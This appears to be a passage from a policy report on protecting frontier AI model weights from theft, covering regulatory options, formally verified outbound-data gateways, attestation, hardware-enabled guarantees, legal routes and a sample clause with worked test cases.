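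The health regime shows why independent checks matter. It covers more than a million organizations and at first relied mostly on their own assessments. When the government began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30 percent, at one point reaching 60, while complaints rose. Defense contractors also certified their own security until audits in 2019 found missing controls, and many now need an outside assessment.

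An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, which makes the nuclear model more practical. Mitch and colleagues set out four options and rated them:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
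| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

They don't recommend one option for every case. They write that government-led regimes and strict standards may be justified if officials believe that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A more measured view of the risk would favor the lighter options. The ratings are judgments, because there was too little public data to establish which regimes had produced the best security.

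In the mandatory version, companies would report serious incidents within 72 hours and undergo government break-in tests. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million added each day. At that rate, 12 days of violation would cost more than the high estimate for putting a verified hypervisor under 1,000 servers. But the study also suggests capping fines at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. A company with $100 million in revenue would risk only $2 million, which is less than the low estimate. For small companies, the threat of suspension would therefore matter more than the fine.

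The study leaves the technical controls for others to define. Whoever defines them would have to decide whether to require proofs and, if so, what must be proved.

### Which facilities and which component

A rule could select facilities by the computing power used to train a model, by what the model can do, or by who uses it.

Training computation is the easiest to count, and a company knows it in advance. Mitch and colleagues suggest 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for the strictest tier. But a threshold based on training doesn't track where a model's weights are now. A small inference site may do no training and still hold a complete copy. A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers and stay below the threshold with much of the same ability.

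Selecting by capability is closer to what matters, but a company can test a model only once it exists, when its weights may already be on poorly protected machines. Classified tests like those in the executive order also make it hard for a company to predict the result. Selecting by use is simplest for a buyer, who can write the requirement into the contract, but it protects only the buyer's copy. A thief can still steal the same weights from the company's other servers.

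The first two work best together. Training computation could determine who has to prepare, and capability could determine which weights need full protection. The protection would apply wherever a usable copy is kept. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting attacks by the most capable states. Their strictest controls apply to any system with direct access to a "covered model", although the company decides which models to cover. Because buildings and chips take years to plan, they want companies to prepare early enough to switch to full protection within six months.

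Choosing which components to cover is easier, because few are ready. A rule could already require proofs for the gateway that limits outgoing data. It would be too early to require them for the hypervisor under the GPUs, because nobody has finished the proofs for the GPU's connection to memory. A rule covering GPU firmware would have to bind the manufacturer, because AI companies don't have the source code.

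### Naming the property

The simplest rule would require a specific product, such as seL4. Inspectors could check compliance quickly. But a company could comply by running an unverified configuration of seL4, and it could not legally switch to a better kernel until someone amended the rule.

A rule that names a property avoids both problems. Mitch and colleagues found that the usual drawback of such outcome-based rules is that inspectors disagree about what is good enough. Stating the property formally largely removes this drawback. Two inspectors may disagree about whether a network is "adequately" protected, but they will get the same answer if they run the same proof checker on the same theorem. They can still disagree about whether it is the right theorem and whether its assumptions are realistic.

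So who writes the theorem matters a great deal. Vendors know their products best, but they have a reason to choose a theorem that is easy to prove. Industry groups also have the expertise, but reviewers found that the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards left out some recognized best practices. A government agency is more independent but slower. A reasonable division of the work would have the agency publish the theorem after companies and outside researchers have tried to find gaps in it, and have vendors write the proofs.

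Checking an existing proof takes little effort, so the regulator should recheck every proof itself. Its few experts can then focus on the proofs' assumptions, which need human judgment. The rule should require the operator to declare every assumption about the system, from its boot code to its memory chips, and to give evidence for each, because a list without evidence would be too easy to copy from the last application.

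### Patches and attestation

A strict rule would ban any code without a current proof, so an operator who learned of a serious flaw would have to leave it unpatched or shut down until the fix was verified. A grace period would ease this problem, and Mitch and colleagues suggest 30 days to correct critical failures. But attackers could exploit the system during that time, and proof repairs sometimes take longer. One small change to seL4 took about a person-year to verify.

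A better solution is a fallback that doesn't depend on the software, such as a slower link with its speed fixed in hardware. The operator can then install the patch at once and repair the proof later, while the link enforces the limit.

The regulator also needs to know that the approved program is the one running. A signed hash proves this only if it is recent, because an operator could record a valid message in January and send it again in June. The usual remedy is a challenge:

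`regulator → gateway: a random number, never used before`
`gateway → regulator: signature over (that number, hash of the running program)`

The January signature covers a different number, so the regulator would reject it in June. Attackers who can open a machine have forged attestations on several products, so the regulator would still have to send inspectors.

### Hardware that enforces the rule

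A more ambitious approach builds enforcement into the AI hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a design called flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip checks the chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. If the aim is only to check past behavior, the enclosure just has to show signs of tampering afterwards. To guarantee future behavior, it has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get around the rules.

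The rules could cover more than security. Petrie and Aarne work through an example in which the processors on many chips together count the operations in a training run, so a company could show that it stayed under an agreed limit without revealing its model. The device accepts new rules only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance approve them.

This design would be a good target for verification because the guarantee processor can run little software, and because outsiders have to trust that it contains no flaws or hidden ways to spy on the owner. Stakeholders could refuse any update that came without a proof.

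The timetable is the main problem. Petrie and Aarne want large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimate that chips with built-in devices would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI after the manufacturer starts work. If work started in December 2026, that would happen in mid-2030 at the earliest. Adding the device to existing chips would be quicker, but attackers could detach it more easily.

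Their rough guess is that companies would accept extra costs of 1 or 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 percent with strong support from leaders. The earlier estimate for a verified hypervisor was 2 to 16 percent of a cluster's running cost. By that standard, the low end would be acceptable for an ordinary regulation, but the high end would be far too expensive.

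Public money could lower the cost. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group ARI, urges the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. It also urges Congress to fund AI security research and authorize the executive branch to set minimum security standards. A government that requires a verified gateway could also pay for the first one and publish it, so that small companies could comply without hiring proof experts. By the earlier estimate, this would cost $0.9 million to $6 million, less than one of the larger fines in RAND's proposal.

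### Legal routes

| Route | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government purchasing | Companies that sell to the government | Companies can decline, and agencies can waive the rule |
| Operating license | Every covered facility in the country | Needs a new law and a well-staffed regulator |
| Export-license condition | Foreign buyers of controlled chips | Inspection abroad is difficult |
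| Liability protection | Companies that fear lawsuits | Rewards the certificate even if it proves little |
| Insurance | Companies that buy cover | Insurers have almost no data on stolen weights |

Purchasing rules are the quickest way to set a requirement in the United States, because Section 1513 already exists. The requirement should start with something vendors can supply now, since agencies that can't get a compliant product tend to bypass the rule. For example, when the federal program that approves cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services.

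Licensing is the only route in the table that covers every copy of a model within a country. It makes most sense for the few facilities that hold the most capable models. An export condition could apply the same standard to chips sold abroad, which would also reduce the incentive to move abroad. But a seller has little leverage once the chips have arrived, unless it can withhold the next shipment or the chips need a renewed permit to keep running. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would require such a permit.

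A 2002 American law is a precedent for liability protection. It limits what companies that sell approved anti-terrorism products have to pay if those products fail in an attack. A similar limit for verified gateways would attract vendors, but it would also remove some of their reason to look for flaws after approval. The limit should therefore lapse if the vendor hid an assumption or ignored a known bug.

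Insurance would work well if insurers could price it, but none has the records to estimate the chance of a theft or how much a verified gateway would reduce it. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year of a theft that costs it $1 billion, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. If a verified gateway halved that chance, an insurer could cut the premium by $5 million a year, enough to pay for the gateway in little more than a year even at the high estimate.

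### A sample clause

The clause below covers a facility that only runs a finished model, for example on behalf of a government agency. It assumes that the smallest usable copy of the weights takes up 250 gigabytes.

> 1. This clause applies to every facility that holds a usable copy of a designated model's weights and uses it only to answer requests.
> 2. All data leaving the facility by wire, fiber or radio must pass through a gateway.
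> 3. In any period of *t* seconds, including periods with restarts, the gateway may pass at most 1,000,000 + 32,000 × *t* bytes to the outside, whatever the machines inside do. Each packet counts at its full size, or as 1,000 bytes if it is smaller. Facilities that hold the same model share this allowance.
> 4. If software enforces the limit, the operator must supply a machine-checked proof that the compiled program satisfies the regulator's published formal version of paragraph 3. If hardware alone fixes the speed, measurements are enough.
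> 5. The operator must declare every assumption of the proof and supply evidence for each.
> 6. The regulator must rerun the proof, plant errors in copies of the gateway, and confirm that the proof fails for those copies.
> 7. The gateway must answer the regulator's challenges with signed evidence that it is running the approved kernel, settings and byte counter.
> 8. The operator may install an unproved change at any time if it first moves all output to a link whose hardware enforces the limit in paragraph 3.
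> 9. The regulator must review the numbers in this clause and the formal version of paragraph 3 every two years. The clause stays in force during the review.

The limit follows from choosing 90 days as the shortest acceptable time for a theft. Ninety days at 32,000 bytes a second is about 249 gigabytes, just under a full copy. At 200 bytes a second for each answer, the facility could serve about 160 people at once.

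The 1,000-byte minimum limits how much data a thief could leak through packet timing, because it allows at most 32 packets a second over the long run. Even if a thief could hide two bytes in the timing of each packet, that would add only 64 bytes a second, or 0.2 percent of the allowance. The clause can therefore leave timing out of the proof, which helps because seL4's proofs don't model time.

### Three tests of the clause

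In the first case, an operator builds the gateway on the 64-bit RISC-V version of seL4, which has proofs of integrity and confidentiality and one that reaches the compiled code. The gateway has three partitions, with permission to send data in one direction:

`inner driver → byte counter → outer driver`

The kernel's proofs establish that information from the inside can reach the outer driver only through the byte counter, though they don't cover timing. Neither driver needs a proof. If attackers take over the outer driver, they can resend data it has already received, but they can't get more out of the facility than the counter has passed. User requests come in over a separate data diode, so the incoming route can't carry anything out.

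The gateway passes once the operator proves the byte counter correct and connects that proof to the kernel's, and the board has a chip that can sign attestations and network cards that can't write to memory by themselves. Under paragraph 5, the declared assumptions would include the boot code, the assembly and the startup settings.

However, a plain serial link running at 320,000 bits a second would also pass, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and paragraph 4 is written to allow this. The verified gateway is worth building only if it does something a fixed-speed link can't, such as giving each user a separate allowance. A rule that named seL4 would have forced the operator to buy the more complicated device for no benefit.

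In the second case, a firm submits a gateway with two million lines of AI-written proof. Its theorem looks right:

`firm's theorem: counter ≤ 1,000,000 + 32,000 × t`
`clause requires: bytes passed to the outside ≤ 1,000,000 + 32,000 × t`

The firm has proved a theorem about a counter variable in its program. The theorem would still be true if the program passed packets without increasing the counter, so the weights could leave at full speed. The submission fails paragraph 4 because the firm has to prove the regulator's statement, not its own. Under paragraph 6, the regulator also deletes the line that increases the counter and reruns the proof. The proof still succeeds, which shows that the theorem doesn't depend on the program counting packets.

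A more determined firm could prove the right statement under a convenient assumption, such as that machines inside never send malformed packets. The words "whatever the machines inside do" rule out that assumption. Catching others will depend on an expert reading the declared list of assumptions, and an overworked expert may miss one.

In the third case, someone finds a serious flaw. If it is in a driver, the operator can fix it the same night, because the drivers are outside the proof and paragraph 7 doesn't cover them. If it is in the kernel and the fix breaks the proof, the operator moves all output to a serial link running at 115,200 bits a second and installs the fix. The link carries about 11,520 bytes a second, so the number of people served at once drops from 160 to about 57. A thief who took every byte for 30 days would get 30 gigabytes, or 12 percent of the smallest usable copy.

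The fallback needs no deadline because the slow link alone satisfies paragraph 3. The operator still has a reason to finish the proof, which would nearly triple the number of people the facility can serve.

### Objections to a mandate

Rules tend to outlast the technology they were written for, as the chemical regime's outdated guidance did. A clause that names a property stays current longer than one that names a product, but its numbers will also go out of date. If someone finds a way to compress the model to 100 gigabytes, the 90 days in the clause become 36. Paragraph 9 therefore requires regular reviews. It keeps the clause in force in the meantime because the chemical program's authority expired and left no enforceable standard.

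A second objection is that a company's security staff have limited time and most intruders don't attack kernels. This is a good argument against requiring verified hypervisors now, since that could occupy dozens of scarce specialists while the serving software above them remained easy to break into. It is a weaker argument against requiring the gateway, which needs three to ten person-years of work and limits the theft of weights over the network however the intruder got in. Even so, a regulator should not accept a proof as a substitute for ordinary measures such as hardware login keys.

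Companies might also move their computing abroad. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict rules could help foreign competitors who don't face them. The gateway costs too little to drive companies away, at no more than about 1.4 percent of the three-year running cost of the 1,000-server cluster. But the byte limit would make a public chatbot impossible, and a government that imposed it on every AI data center would drive most of them out. The clause therefore has to stay limited to special facilities, unless other countries adopt it too.

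The most worrying objection is that a certificate could give false assurance. Managers who have one may stop looking for problems, and one security expert whom RAND interviewed warned that companies treat detailed rules as boxes to check. Proof could make this worse, because "mathematically proved" sounds final. The certificate should therefore state in one sentence what the proof does and doesn't cover, such as "This gateway limits how fast data can leave; it does not protect passwords, private conversations or disks." The rule should also forbid advertising the certificate without that sentence, because a sales department could otherwise leave it out.

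### Cheaper rules

| Rule | What it stops | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory-safe code | Buffer overflows and similar bugs | Logic errors, stolen passwords |
| Isolation from the internet | Remote intruders | Insiders, infected files and hardware |
| Red-team tests | Weaknesses that the testers find | Weaknesses that they miss |
| Limit on outgoing data | Fast theft of weights over the network | Disks, small secrets, copying through answers |

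Memory-safe code is a sensible requirement for new software such as gateways and request checkers, where it adds little work. For Linux and GPU drivers, it would mean rewriting millions of lines, so a rule could only require a plan for moving to memory-safe code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has urged software makers to publish such plans but has not required them to.

Isolation from the internet stops more attacks than any kernel proof, and an inspector can check much of it by following the cables. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to everything involved in developing, training and internally running a covered model. It is cheap to install but makes daily work harder, because staff have to bring in outside data through a screening area. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect data designed to sabotage an AI system. They also limit the bandwidth out of the areas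 that hold weights, using hardware rather than proof.

Red-team tests have become much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the UK's hardest test network for a median of $168 a run, so a regulator could attack a copy of a facility's network a thousand times for about $168,000. Such tests are good at finding stolen passwords and forgotten ports, which a kernel proof doesn't cover. But they can't prove that no attack exists, and a thousand runs of one model may all miss the same vulnerability.

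An ordinary AI data center should start with red-team tests and strict control of outgoing traffic, because they address more of the likely attacks for less money. A facility for the most sensitive models should add isolation and a hard byte limit, and any software that enforces the limit should be formally verified. A government could begin by requiring hypervisor vendors to publish their theorems and assumptions. This would cost vendors little, let buyers compare products, and let the regulator see when the proofs covered the GPU.
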